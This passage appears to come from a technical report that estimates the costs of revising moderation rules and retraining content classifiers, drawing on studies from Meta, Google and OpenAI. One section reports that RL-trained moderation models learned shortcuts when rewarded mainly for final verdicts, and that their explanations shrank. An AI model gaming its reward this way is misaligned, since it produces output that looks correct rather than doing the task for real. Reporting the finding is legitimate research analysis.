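Annotators then have to learn the new guideline. Facebook (2021) told the Oversight Board that it used short videos for minor updates and instructor-led classes for larger ones, over the two weeks before it published a rule and began to enforce it. Lu and colleagues employed 20 expert moderators, who labelled in five rounds. Reviewers blindly rechecked 10% of each round, and the moderators redid the work unless agreement exceeded 95%.

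The cost of the labelling itself is

items × annotators per item × time per item × hourly wage.

Relabelling all 40,000 comments, with three annotators per comment each taking 30 seconds and earning $20 an hour, takes 1,000 hours and costs $20,000. Relabelling only the 8,000 affected comments takes 200 hours and costs $4,000. The time and the wage are assumptions, and the cost is very sensitive to both. In a study by Korre and colleagues, legal experts judging tweets against three countries' laws took about 84 seconds per judgement, excluding time spent reading the laws. At that speed, the full job would cost $56,000, or $168,000 with specialists paid $60 an hour.

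Larger training sets make hand labelling harder to afford. *Summarize, Judge, Refine*, a paper from Meta, used about 120,000 advertisements. If three people each spent 30 seconds labelling every advertisement, the work would take about 3,000 hours in total. A larger model supplied nearly all of the labels, and specialists corrected the labels of only about 2,000 test examples.

### Finding the affected examples

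The $4,000 estimate applies only if the forum has a list of the 8,000 affected comments. Lu and colleagues know exactly how many of their labels changed because moderators checked every post in the dataset for the exemptions. Doing the same would cost the forum $20,000, which is the expense it was trying to avoid.

An exemption does narrow the search, because only comments labelled "violating" can be affected. Any insult to a public figure that annotators missed under the old rule already has the label that the new rule requires. The forum's options look like this, if a search finds 80% of the affected comments:

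| What annotators reread | Comments | Hours | Cost | Affected comments missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 40,000 | 1,000 | $20,000 | 0 |
| Everything labelled "violating" | 16,000 | 400 | $8,000 | 0 |
| Candidates from a search | 10,000 | 250 | $5,000 | 1,600 |
| A perfect list | 8,000 | 200 | $4,000 | 0 |

Lu and colleagues suggest updating their library of stored cases with two searches. The first uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Moderators pick some examples that the new rule affects, and the system retrieves the stored cases closest to them. The second is a keyword search for the people or subjects that the rule concerns. Moderators then read the results and change labels where necessary.

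On the forum, such a search would find insults that mention a minister or a mayor, but it could easily miss "that clown in city hall" or a reply that reads only "he's a moron". The 1,600 missed comments would therefore differ from the ones it found, and the model would learn the new rule for titles and the old one for nicknames. The forum could discover this by paying annotators $150 to check 300 of the 6,000 "violating" comments that the search did not return. About 80 of them would be affected. Rereading all 6,000 would cost $3,000, so for a training set of this size the forum should probably skip the search and recheck everything labelled "violating".

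Some exemptions are much easier to search for. Meta used to presume that a post broke its rules if it called someone on its list of dangerous individuals "shaheed", an Arabic honorific often translated as "martyr". According to Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse*, it now allows the word unless the post contains signals of violence or praises dangerous individuals or organisations. A search for the word and its variant spellings would find most of the affected examples, though people would still have to read each one for signals of violence.

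If the forum had widened its rule instead, the affected comments would be among the 24,000 that annotators had labelled harmless. Rereading those would cost $12,000.

Platforms that train on their moderators' past decisions may not notice that old labels need attention. Facebook had misplaced a 2017 guidance note on its rule about dangerous individuals and organisations, and the Oversight Board asked it to remove from its training data the errors that moderators had made without the note. Facebook declined, explaining that its systems learn from moderators' answers to a fixed set of questions, and that the note was not one of those questions, so no training data came directly from it. That reasoning is weak, because a moderator without the note may answer the same question differently, and Facebook acknowledged that such notes make moderators' decisions more accurate.

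### Refitting, testing and deploying

Fitting a small model is the cheap part. Training a model the size of BERT might take three passes through the 40,000 comments. At an assumed 100 comments a second and $3 an hour for a graphics processor, one run would take 20 minutes and cost $1, so the forum could try 20 settings for $20. Larger models cost more. Lu and colleagues used a server with 32 high-end graphics processors for their experiments, which included fully fine-tuning a model with 35 billion parameters. At the same price per processor, a day on that server would cost about $2,300.

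The forum then has to choose a new threshold. If the model can't tell whether a named person is a public figure, it will now score insults to that person in the middle of the range, because half of the similar examples are allowed. With the old threshold, the model might stop flagging insults to ordinary members.

Testing a classifier after a rule change can cost more than relabelling its training data. Suppose the forum has a gold set of 29,000 random comments, which contains the roughly 290 violations needed to detect a ten-point fall in recall. The people who wrote the rule can recheck those 290 in about ten hours. If half are insults to public figures, which the new rule allows, only 145 violations remain, and a measured recall of 80% could be off by six or seven points either way. Getting back to 290 means labelling another 29,000 random comments, which would take about 250 hours and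 cost about $5,000. Relabelling the 8,000 affected training examples would cost less.

According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares a new AI system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deployment, and deploys only systems that consistently do better than its current methods. When the forum runs its old and new classifiers side by side, they should differ mainly on insults to public figures. If they often differ on other comments, the retraining has changed something the forum did not intend to change. Running both classifiers can also expose software faults. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of posts Meta removed by mistake.

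With policy staff and engineers at an assumed $60 an hour, the whole revision might cost this much:

| Step | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the guideline, with worked examples | 60 staff hours | $3,600 |
| Train 20 annotators for four hours each | 80 annotator hours | $1,600 |
| Relabel the 16,000 "violating" examples | 400 annotator hours | $8,000 |
| Blindly recheck 10% of the new labels | 40 annotator hours | $800 |
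| Refit the model 20 times | 7 hours of computing | $20 |
| Update and extend the gold set | 250 annotator hours, 10 staff hours | $5,600 |
| Reset the threshold, compare versions and deploy | 40 staff hours | $2,400 |
| Total | | About $22,000 |

Relabelling and rechecking make up 40% of the total cost. A perfect list of the affected examples would halve that part but reduce the total by only a fifth. The other $13,200 is almost the same whether the amendment changes 8,000 labels or 80, so a forum that amends its rules often would save money by grouping small amendments.

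### What the annotators have to read

Relabelling also exposes annotators to more abuse per hour than ordinary labelling. Rereading the 16,000 "violating" comments three times means 48,000 readings, or 2,400 for each of 20 annotators, nearly all of abusive comments. A random sample of 2,400 comments would contain about 24 violations. Relabelling all 40,000 comments would expose each annotator to the same 2,400 violations, but over 50 hours instead of 20.

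If the forum revised its rule on violence or sexual abuse, annotators would read much worse material than insults to ministers. Repeated exposure to such material can harm people, and an hourly wage doesn't measure the harm. The forum can pay for some protection, such as breaks, shorter shifts and counselling. Fifteen paid minutes of rest for every hour of relabelling would raise the cost from $8,000 to $10,000. The forum can also ask a third person to read a comment only when the first two disagree.

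### The cost of waiting

Gathering enough training examples can be slow and expensive, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). *Summarize, Judge, Refine* reports that a policy change takes weeks of data collection, labelling and training. *CoPE* reports, from its authors' experience, that rules have historically changed faster than platforms could update their trained classifiers.

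The forum might need a week each for the guideline, annotator training, relabelling and testing, then two weeks to run both versions. Hiring more annotators would shorten only some of those steps.

If the forum publishes the exemption on the first day, the old classifier makes new mistakes for all six weeks. Half of the 10,000 daily violations are now allowed, but the classifier flags them at the same rate as before. The last row uses the higher threshold from the earlier example, and assumes that insults to public figures score like other violations:

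| | Violations flagged | Newly allowed insults flagged | Other innocent comments flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the exemption | 8,000 | None | 9,900 | 45% |
| After, same threshold | 4,000 | 4,000 | 9,900 | 22% |
| After, higher threshold | 3,000 | 3,000 | 2,970 | 33% |

The rule change halves precision in a day, although neither the model nor the comments have changed. Raising the threshold removes 70% of the ordinary wrong flags but only a quarter of the flags on newly allowed insults, because the classifier scores these insults as high as real violations. The higher threshold also increases the number of real violations missed from 1,000 to 2,000 a day.

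If the forum removes everything the classifier flags, it will wrongly remove 168,000 newly allowed comments in six weeks. If paying annotators double for the relabelling cost an extra $8,000 and brought the launch forward by a week, it would prevent 28,000 wrong removals at about 29 cents each, which many forums would think worthwhile.

The forum could instead keep the old rule until the new classifier is ready. The Oversight Board recommended that Meta develop the technical capability first and then change its rules to let adults post their own personal data in political protests. In August 2026 Meta listed the recommendation as partly accepted and still in progress. Waiting avoids a contradiction between the published rule and the classifier's decisions, but it keeps users under the old rule for longer.

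Appeals will catch some of the mistakes, but nine in ten users whose comments the forum wrongly removed never appeal. At the appeal rates assumed earlier, daily appeals rise from 1,390 to about 1,590, and moderators overturn 87% of them instead of 71%.

A reversal may also come too late to matter. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) examined 206,724 post labels that the social network Bluesky reversed. The median time from posting to reversal was 44 to 47 days for spam and general warning labels, 12 to 15 days for "rude" and "intolerant", and 21 hours for self-harm. Most of these reversals seem to have corrected automated mistakes rather than followed rule changes, but they show how long a wrong label can last.

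The forum would also have to decide whether to apply the new rules to comments it removed before the change. Meta applies its current rules to everything on its platforms, regardless of when users posted it. If the forum did the same for removed comments, it would have about 1.5 million from the past year to consider restoring. The new classifier could rescore them cheaply, so the forum would not have to wait for each user to appeal.

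### Meta's revision of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta renamed its hate speech rule "hateful conduct" and allowed several things it had banned. The Oversight Board's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025) describes one of these changes in detail. The rule has two tiers, and only the first protects immigrants. Meta moved allegations of less serious crimes from the first tier to the second, so users may now claim that most migrants are thieves, though still not that most are violent criminals.

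According to Fortune (2025), the new rule also lets users call gay people mentally ill. *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) reports that Meta deleted its statement that hate speech creates an environment of intimidation and exclusion.

The training posts affected by the change to allegations of crime would be hard to find. A search for posts that call migrants criminals would return both the newly allowed ones and the ones still banned, and people would have to read each post to tell which crime it alleged. They would also have to check whether the post clearly refers to more than half of the group, because the ban applies only then.

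Meta appears to have changed the rule before its reviewers had learned it. Platformer's *Inside Meta’s dehumanizing new speech policies for trans people* reports that employees and contractors began to learn what the changes meant in practice two days after the announcement. In 2021, Facebook had described two weeks of training before publishing a rule change. The Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* criticises Meta for announcing the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure. In *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024), a page updated in June 2025, Meta replied that it had assessed the risks beforehand. A much smaller change can take months. The same page reports that in June several teams were still assessing one Polish word that the Board had asked Meta in April to add to its list of slurs.

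Most of what Meta disclosed about its classifiers is in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta had estimated that 10% to 20% of its removals in December 2024, apart from those in large spam attacks, might have been mistakes. It then audited its automated systems and, while it worked on them, turned off those that made too many mistakes. It gave other classifiers more signals, raised thresholds, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. The report does not mention relabelling old examples, retraining a classifier on the new wording, or how long either would take.

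Meta reported that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by the end of March, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. The adjustment therefore took months. The reductions don't show that the classifiers had learned the new rule, because Meta was removing much less, which by itself reduces the number of mistakes. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter, the fewest since 2018. That drop could come from the narrower rule, the higher thresholds, or Meta's decision to wait for user reports before acting on less severe violations, and the published totals don't separate these effects.

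Meta also reported that the prevalence of violating content had stayed largely the same in most categories. That is weak evidence that enforcement against hateful conduct held up, because posts the new rule allows no longer count as violating. The *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives the precision of Meta's enforcement worldwide as about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram in mid-2026. Those figures cover all its rules together, so they don't show how accurately its classifiers apply the revised rule on hateful conduct.

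## Retraining with fewer new labels

Relabelling and rechecking the 16,000 old "violating" comments accounted for $8,800 of the forum's bill of about $22,000, but the forum could spend less on this. The exemption for insults to public figures left the 24,000 "not violating" labels correct, so the forum could keep those, relabel a random 2,000 of the "violating" comments for $1,000 and discard the other 14,000. About 1,000 of the 2,000 would still be violations. Whether a classifier trained on 1,000 violations can match one trained on 8,000 depends largely on the pretrained model it starts from and on which comments the forum picks.

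### Choosing which comments to label

The most common form of active learning is uncertainty sampling. *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, a 1994 paper, found that it could sharply reduce the amount of text people had to label. The forum would send annotators the comments its current model was least certain about, retrain on everything labelled so far, and repeat until it had spent its budget.

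Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022), in *Is More Data Better?*, simulated this with Wikipedia comments that already had labels for personal attacks. They hid the labels of 20,000 comments and revealed them in batches of 50 as a small pretrained model asked for them:

| Share of comments that were abusive | Macro F1 with all 20,000 labels | Best macro F1 with up to 2,000 chosen labels | Chosen labels needed for 90% of the full-data score |
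|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.920 | 0.920 | 170 |
| 10% | 0.859 | 0.866 | 170 |
| 5% | 0.807 | 0.855 | 220 |

Most of the reduction in labels came from the pretrained model. When abuse was rare, random selection needed only 100 to 150 more labels to reach the same 90% mark. Choosing which comments to label helped mainly because it found more abuse, which made the labelled set more balanced. The forum's violations are rarer than any in the experiment, which suggests that choosing comments would help more there. But the abuse in these datasets was mostly explicit, and Kirk and colleagues warn that comments with uncertain model predictions may take longer to label and be more harmful to read.

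Ghose and Nguyen (2024), in *On the Fragility of Active Learners for Text Classification*, found much less benefit. They compared four selection strategies with random sampling on five general text datasets. The strategies did worse in 51.8% of comparisons, and the average effect was a loss of 0.74%. With RoBERTa, a pretrained model fine-tuned as a whole, the strategies did worse only 7.7% of the time, but the average gain was 1%. A builder can't check in advance whether a strategy will help, because the comparison needs the labels that the strategy is supposed to save. For the forum, the best reason to use active learning is that violations are rare.

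After the rule change, the old classifier is still confident that "The transport minister is an idiot for cancelling the night buses" is a violation, so uncertainty sampling would seldom send such comments to annotators. The forum should start with a random sample of flagged comments. In a sample of 400, about 90 would be newly allowed insults and another 90 would still be violations. Three labels per comment would cost $200. Once the classifier has trained on these labels, its uncertainty will start to reflect the new rule.

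Active learning also biases the sample. Training minimises the average loss over the labelled comments, and these no longer resemble the forum's traffic. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, correct for this by weighting each example according to its chance of selection. If the builder labels *M* items from a pool of *N*, and the item picked at step *m* had probability *q* of being picked then, its weight is

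1 + (*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*) × (1/((*N* − *m* + 1)*q*) − 1).

If every remaining comment is equally likely to be selected, the weight is 1. If the forum labels a small part of a large pool, the weight is close to 1/(*Nq*), so a comment with ten times the average chance of selection gets a weight of about 0.1. Every comment must have some chance of selection, which the forum can ensure by picking a few at random in each round.

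Farquhar and colleagues found that the weights helped simple models such as linear regression, but could be useless or harmful when training neural networks, which sometimes benefit from the bias the weights remove. The forum can therefore train on its chosen sample without weights, but it should apply them if it uses that sample to estimate precision or the base rate.

For *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025) surveyed 144 people who work on language processing. Of the 33 who described a recent project with human annotators, 28 would use active learning again. Their complaints included poor tools, setup time, biased samples and datasets that depended on the model used to select the examples. The survey probably overstates satisfaction, because the researchers recruited partly by writing to people who had published on active learning.

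### Tuning a large model on tens or hundreds of examples

If pretraining already supplies most of what a classifier needs, a larger pretrained model might need very few labels. Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone* using prompt-tuning, which trains a few vectors placed in front of the text and leaves the language model unchanged. For PaLM, a Google model with 62 billion parameters, they trained 81,920 numbers per task. One copy of the model could then serve many rules, each with its own vectors.

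The table shows F1 on offensive messages from three dialogue datasets. The BERT scores come from earlier work that fine-tuned it on 24,000 examples:

| Dataset | BERT, 24,000 examples | PaLM, 80 examples | PaLM, 2,000 examples | T5 XXL, 80 examples | T5 XXL, 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Single messages written to fool a classifier | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.91 |
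| Conversations | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.48 |

With 80 examples, PaLM roughly matched or beat BERT. T5 XXL, which has 11 billion parameters, failed with the same number because it mostly predicted the more common class. A forum that tried this with too small a model might wrongly conclude that it needed a better guideline.

Besides the 80 training examples, the team used 500 labelled examples to decide which version of each prompt to keep. Half of the 80 were offensive, so the forum would need to find 40 violations to match. Only 0.5% of its comments violate the new rule, so finding 40 by random search would mean reading about 8,000 comments. Finding them among flagged comments would mean reading only about 180, but the model would then see no examples of what the old classifier misses.

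Mozes and colleagues also warn that a dataset written by one person may carry that person's biases, since fewer people review the policy. But a forum can easily reread 80 examples and correct them.

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how Google's advertising team later combined small datasets with active selection. A language model first labels a large set of ads from a written prompt, such as a definition of clickbait. The system groups similar ads within each label, looks for overlapping groups, and picks pairs of near-identical ads that the model gave opposite labels. Experts label these pairs, and the team randomly splits their labels into fine-tuning and evaluation sets. The cycle repeats until the model stops improving.

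The team compared this with fine-tuning on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels. The scores are Cohen's kappa between the model and the experts:

| Task | Experts with one another | 3.25-billion-parameter model, crowd labels | Same model, expert labels | 1.8-billion-parameter model, crowd and expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.24 and 0.25 |
| Harder | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.13 and 0.13 |

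The larger model improved a great deal with about 250 to 400 training examples, while the smaller one hardly changed. The crowd's labels had a kappa of only 0.59 and 0.41 with the experts', so the experiment changed the quality of the labels as well as their number and selection. Better selection may therefore not be the main reason for the improvement. The evaluation ads came from the same selection process, and about 40% of them were violations, against under 1% in real traffic, so the scores don't show how the model would perform in real traffic.

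For the simpler task, using expert labels would cut the number of examples about 150-fold but the cost only about ninefold. Experts labelled about 650 examples for training and evaluation, which would cost about $1,800 if two experts judged each one, at 84 seconds a judgement and $60 an hour. At the forum's usual rates, 100,000 crowd labels, one per example, would cost about $16,700.

### Updating the old model with new examples

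The forum could also keep its existing classifier and continue training it on new examples alone, which researchers call continual learning. This risks catastrophic forgetting, because all of the model's judgements depend on the same parameters. Training changes them to reduce the loss on the new examples, without penalising mistakes on old material. If the forum continued training on 2,000 newly allowed insults to public figures, every label would be "not violating", and the model could fit them all by scoring every comment as harmless.

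In *ARGUS* (2026), a paper on moderating advertisements, a model's recall on old policies was 0.432 after plain fine-tuning on new ones, compared with 0.858 for a model trained specially for the old policies. A similar loss would halve the number of slurs and threats that the forum's classifier catches. The paper's own method kept recall on the old policies at 0.841.

One remedy is elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for the old task. The penalty also makes new judgements harder to learn. *ARGUS* reports that such methods reduced forgetting but adapted poorly to the new policies.

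Another remedy is replay, which mixes stored old examples into the new training data. *Knowledge-guided Continual Learning for Behavioral Analytics Systems* (2025) tries to improve replay by adding outside knowledge to the stored examples. Replay works well if the old labels are still right, as they are when users invent a new slur. After a rule change, it can teach the classifier the old rule again. If the forum stored a random 2,000 of its 40,000 training comments, about 400 would have the wrong label. The forum would have to relabel the 800 or so marked as violating before using them, which would cost $400.

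*BabelSafe* (2026) reports almost the same F1 under the old and new rules after an update. F1 was 0.97 for both on the simplest user requests, and 0.66 and 0.67 on chatbot responses. But the model receives the written rules with each item, which reduces how much it has to store in its parameters, so the result is weak evidence about classifiers that rely on their parameters alone.

Updating the classifier may sometimes be unnecessary. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) adds a small component that estimates, from a classifier's internal signals, how likely each decision is to conflict with the deployer's policy. The system reverses the decisions most likely to be wrong, and fine-tunes the classifier only if this repair fails within a fixed budget of labels. In tests, it caught up to 81% of the unsafe content that the original classifiers had missed. Sandoval and Topcu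 simulated later change with ten campaigns, each from a category of harm left out of the component's training, and most of the resulting episodes needed no change to the classifier. The campaigns tested new kinds of harm, not reversed labels on material the classifier already recognises.

### Letting a larger model do the labelling

A forum can use a large language model to label its training data under the new guideline, then train its small classifier on those labels. Researchers call this distillation, with the large model as teacher and the small one as student. At an assumed fifth of a cent per comment, labelling all 40,000 would cost $80. The student is cheap enough to run on every comment.

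Google uses this method to keep offensive ads from appearing beside search queries, in a system that handles about 100 billion pairs of queries and ads a day. Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing User Safety*, give the example of an ad for a "Night Out Dress", which is harmless by itself but offensive beside the query "dresses for 8-year-old graduation". They trained the teacher on several thousand human-labelled examples. To find enough rare cases, they linked ads with similar images and landing pages and spread the "offensive" label along the links. The teacher then labelled millions of examples for the student, which was not trained directly on any human labels.

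On a test set labelled by people, the student's area under the precision-recall curve was more than double that of the earlier classifier. In a live experiment, it cut the number of offensive pairs shown by more than 80% without wrongly blocking more harmless ones. That evidence is strong, but the model that judged the live experiment was, like the teacher, built from one of Google's Gemini models, so the two may share blind spots. Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a different architecture to reduce this risk. They also checked it on difficult examples, and when it disagreed with an individual expert, a panel of experts sided with the judge more often than with the expert.

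The student inherits the teacher's systematic errors. Suppose the forum's teacher treats every streamer as a public figure, although the guideline excludes small ones, and insults to small streamers make up 300 of the 5,000 remaining violations a day. The student will learn to allow those insults, and a test on the teacher's labels would count all 300 as correctly allowed. Google's system monitors the student by having the teacher periodically score live traffic, which can show that the student has drifted from the teacher but not that both are wrong.

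Romberg and colleagues surveyed practitioners in the winter of 2024–25, and only 30% thought that generating training data with AI was viable for their tasks. Models have improved a great deal since then.

### Separating the content from the rule

Meta's *Summarize, Judge, Refine* tries to avoid retraining most of the system. A content model describes the material in words, and a policy model uses only that description to decide whether the material breaks the rule. When the rule changes, the builder should need to retrain only the policy model.

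The researchers tested it on misleading advertisements, where the system must compare an ad with the page it links to. One training round goes like this:

1. The content model writes a summary of the ad and another of the landing page.
2. A third model writes altered versions of the summaries. Some contain invented deceptions, and others are harmless but easy to mistake for deception. This step is optional.
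3. The policy model trains on the summaries and their labels, with the text of the rule in its prompt.
4. The content model writes 16 candidate summaries for each example. Training then makes it more likely to write the kind that led the policy model to the right verdict.

The full version ran three rounds. Among the 120,000 training ads, most of them machine-labelled, 45% were misleading. The 2,000 test ads had expert-corrected labels. The baselines were a model that received the rule in a prompt and reasoned step by step without training, ordinary fine-tuning from raw content to label, and two methods that train a model on its own reasoning. All used the same family of language models:

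| Method | F1 on legitimate ads | F1 on misleading ads |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted model, no training | 64.1 | 91.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.3 | 92.9 |
| Retraining on the model's own correct reasoning | 76.2 | 91.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on one model | 72.4 | 90.7 |
| Summaries, neither model trained | 64.9 | 92.2 |
| Summaries, only the policy model trained | 74.2 | 92.5 |
| The same with altered summaries, one round | 74.8 | 92.7 |
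| Full method, three rounds | 79.3 | 93.7 |
| Full method, no real misleading ads in training | 78.2 | 93.6 |

The headline gain of 23.6% is the relative improvement over the prompted model on legitimate ads, from 64.1 to 79.3. The gain over the best trained baseline is three points. Splitting the work between two models made almost no difference until the researchers trained them.

The table also weakens the case for retraining only the policy model, because that version scored slightly below ordinary fine-tuning. The method beat fine-tuning only after several rounds that also trained the content model to write summaries suited to this one rule. A platform that wants the full gain after a rule change may therefore have to retrain both models, though the researchers did not test a rule change.

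The last row is more encouraging. In that version, all the training examples of misleading ads were synthetic, and F1 on misleading ads came within 0.2% of the full-data result. The prompted model already scored 91.8 on that measure, so there was little room for a difference, but F1 on legitimate ads was also within 1.3%. This approach would suit the forum, which has plenty of harmless comments and few violations. However, the training set included about 66,000 legitimate ads, so the result doesn't show that a handful would be enough.

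The test set was also very different from a forum's traffic. The reported precision and recall imply that, after weighting, about 77% of the ads in it were misleading. The full method wrongly flagged 19.5% of legitimate ads. If it wrongly flagged the same share of the forum's clean comments, and 1% of all comments were violating, fewer than one in 20 of its flags would be correct. Ordinary comments are probably easier to recognise as harmless than the ads in this test, but the forum would have to measure that.

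Two models also cost more to run than one. The researchers expect a small text-only policy model to offset this, but they used the same large model in every role, so they did not measure the saving.

The forum's comments are already text, so the summary would mainly add facts, such as who the target is, but it can also leave facts out. Under the old rule, all personal insults were violations, so a content model trained for that rule didn't need to mention whether the target held public office. If it writes only "insults a named person", the policy model can't apply the new exemption, however well the forum retrains it.

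### Learning from repeated attempts

In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), another Meta team, report larger savings with reinforcement learning. Their work is motivated by how expensive expert labels are. Their policy staff label a few hundred examples, then spend a couple of months training reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Getting from a few hundred to a few thousand good labels takes several months and costs at least ten times as much.

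Supervised fine-tuning pushes a model towards the label on each example. In the team's method, the model answers each example many times, writing out its reasoning, and each answer earns a reward *R*. Training makes an answer more or less likely according to

(*R* − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a correct verdict earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and six of eight answers are correct. Each correct answer then scores about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73, so one label gives the model eight pieces of feedback.

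On three of Meta's moderation tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way on a few hundred examples (661 for one task, 200 for another) often matched or beat the same model after supervised fine-tuning on tens of thousands. Adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning on thousands of examples typically raised recall at 90% precision by 5 to 15 percentage points. This gain shrank as the supervised data grew into the tens of thousands.

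The paper's claim of a 100-fold saving is based on one task. The team had a model answer each of 677 examples six times and kept the 61 on which its answers disagreed. Training on those gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for all 677. The formula helps explain this, because if every answer in a group earns the same reward, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that example. Finding disagreements requires no labels, so the forum could do it before paying annotators. However, the paper lists 61 examples with disagreement, 566 easy ones and 76 hard ones, which add up to 703 rather than 677.

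Retraining with fewer labels takes more computing time and engineering. On one task, recall at 90% precision was 0.18 with 16 generated answers per example and 0.65 with 64, but using 64 means generating about 42,000 answers for one pass over 661 examples. Models also learned shortcuts when the reward depended mainly on the final verdict, and their explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Adding rewards for length and sound reasoning raised one model's F1 from 0.49 to 0.61, but a language model did some of that grading, so its errors could also affect the training.

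Trained models also tended to give scores near 0 or 1, which leaves little room to adjust a threshold. On one task, recall at 90% precision was 0.05. It rose to 0.59 when the model made a first decision, answered factual sub-questions and then decided again. A forum that adjusts its threshold to balance missed violations against wrong flags would need a fix like this.

These models read the written policy along with each item, so the few hundred examples taught them to apply a rule that was already in their input. A classifier that has to learn the rule from labels alone would probably need more examples. Liu and colleagues also kept the policies fixed, so their study supports training with fewer labels but doesn't measure what happens when a rule changes.

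### The labels that remain

The small numbers of training examples in these studies leave out much of the labelling, because the researchers also needed labels to choose between versions and to test them:

| Study | Labelled examples for training | Labelled examples for choosing and testing |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 170 to 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Mozes and colleagues, dialogue datasets of single messages | 80 to 2,000 | 3,500 |
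| Krause and Chang | About 250 and 400 | About 150 and 250 |
| *Summarize, Judge, Refine* | About 120,000, mostly machine-labelled | About 2,000, corrected by specialists |

The forum faces the same imbalance. If one of these methods let it relabel only 500 comments, three times each, relabeling would cost $250 instead of $8,800. The total would fall from about $22,000 to about $13,500, including $5,600 for updating and extending the gold set. The forum would still have to rewrite the guideline and train its annotators, since the people who label the gold set need to understand the new rule.

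The forum can save some money on the gold set itself. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, treat the design of such a set as a trade-off between the number of items and the number of people who rate each one. For the price of having 29,000 comments read once, the forum could have about 9,700 read three times. Under the new rule, the larger set would contain about 145 violations and the smaller one about 48, so reading more comments and rechecking only those that someone marks is better for measuring recall. Sampling high-scoring comments more heavily, with weights to correct for it, could further reduce the number of comments needed.

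A language model can help to find candidates for the gold set, but its labels can't replace human ones. If the teacher that labelled the training data also labelled the gold set, the insults to small streamers would again count as correctly allowed. Kumar and colleagues used a model as judge only after comparing it with experts, and they say that their human-rated sets need continuous, expensive updates as ideas of what is offensive change. The old gold set won't work either, because a classifier that had learned the exemption perfectly would be marked wrong for every insult to a minister it allowed.

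## Changing the rules without retraining

A classifier trained on labels stores the forum's rule in its parameters, so the forum has to retrain it whenever the rule changes. If the rule is kept outside the model, as written text or as a set of labelled examples that the system looks up, the forum can edit it directly.

### Giving the model the written rule

A policy-reading classifier receives the platform's guideline as text in its prompt each time it judges a comment, instead of learning it from annotators' labels. *Alignment Inertia* (Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei, 2026) credits a 2025 paper by Palla and colleagues with formalising this approach as "policy-as-prompt".

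In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open language model trained for this job, in a smaller and a larger version (20b and 120b). OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) tells developers to put the policy in the system message, which holds the model's standing instructions, and the content in the user message. It recommends four parts for the policy. The forum's harassment rule might look like this before and after the exemption for insults to public figures:

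| Part of the policy | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Answer 1 if the comment violates the rule and 0 if it does not | Unchanged |
| Definitions | An insult is a remark that demeans a person | Adds: a public figure is anyone who holds or is standing for public office |
| Criteria | Any insult to a person violates the rule | Adds: insults to public figures about their public conduct are allowed |
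| Examples | "The transport minister is an idiot for cancelling the night buses": 1 | The same comment: 0. "The transport minister's son is an idiot": 1 |

The new text applies from the next comment onwards.

The model can return a bare 0 or 1, the number of the clause that the comment broke, or a short reason as well. It writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the developer can set how much reasoning it does. Google's ShieldGemma works differently. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) describes how it turns the model's preference between the words "Yes" and "No" into a probability that the content violates the policy. If the model gives "Yes" a raw score of *a* and "No" a raw score of *b*, then

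probability of a violation = *e*^*a* / (*e*^*a* + *e*^*b*).

With scores of 2 and 1, the probability is 0.73, which is above ShieldGemma's threshold of 0.5. The forum could move that threshold to trade missed violations against wrong flags, which it couldn't do if the classifier returned only 0 or 1. But ShieldGemma gives no reasons, so a moderator can't see which words led to the score.

Long policies are a problem for these models. In OpenAI's early tests, gpt-oss-safeguard worked best with policies of 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly 300 to 450 English words, although it could give reasonable answers with about 10,000 tokens. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* reports that Bluesky's moderation policy has 3,014 words and Meta's has 26,298. A large platform would therefore have to condense its policy or split it by category, and a condensed version may allow or prohibit slightly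 different content from the published one. According to OpenAI, putting several policies into one prompt also reduces accuracy somewhat.

### How accurate the policy readers are

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares gpt-oss-safeguard with other models on three tests. For the first column of scores, each model received several policies at once, and an item counted as correct only if the model labelled it correctly under all of them. The other columns give F1 on the test set from OpenAI's 2022 moderation paper and on ToxicChat, a set of messages to a chatbot.

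| Model | Correct on every policy | F1, 2022 set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
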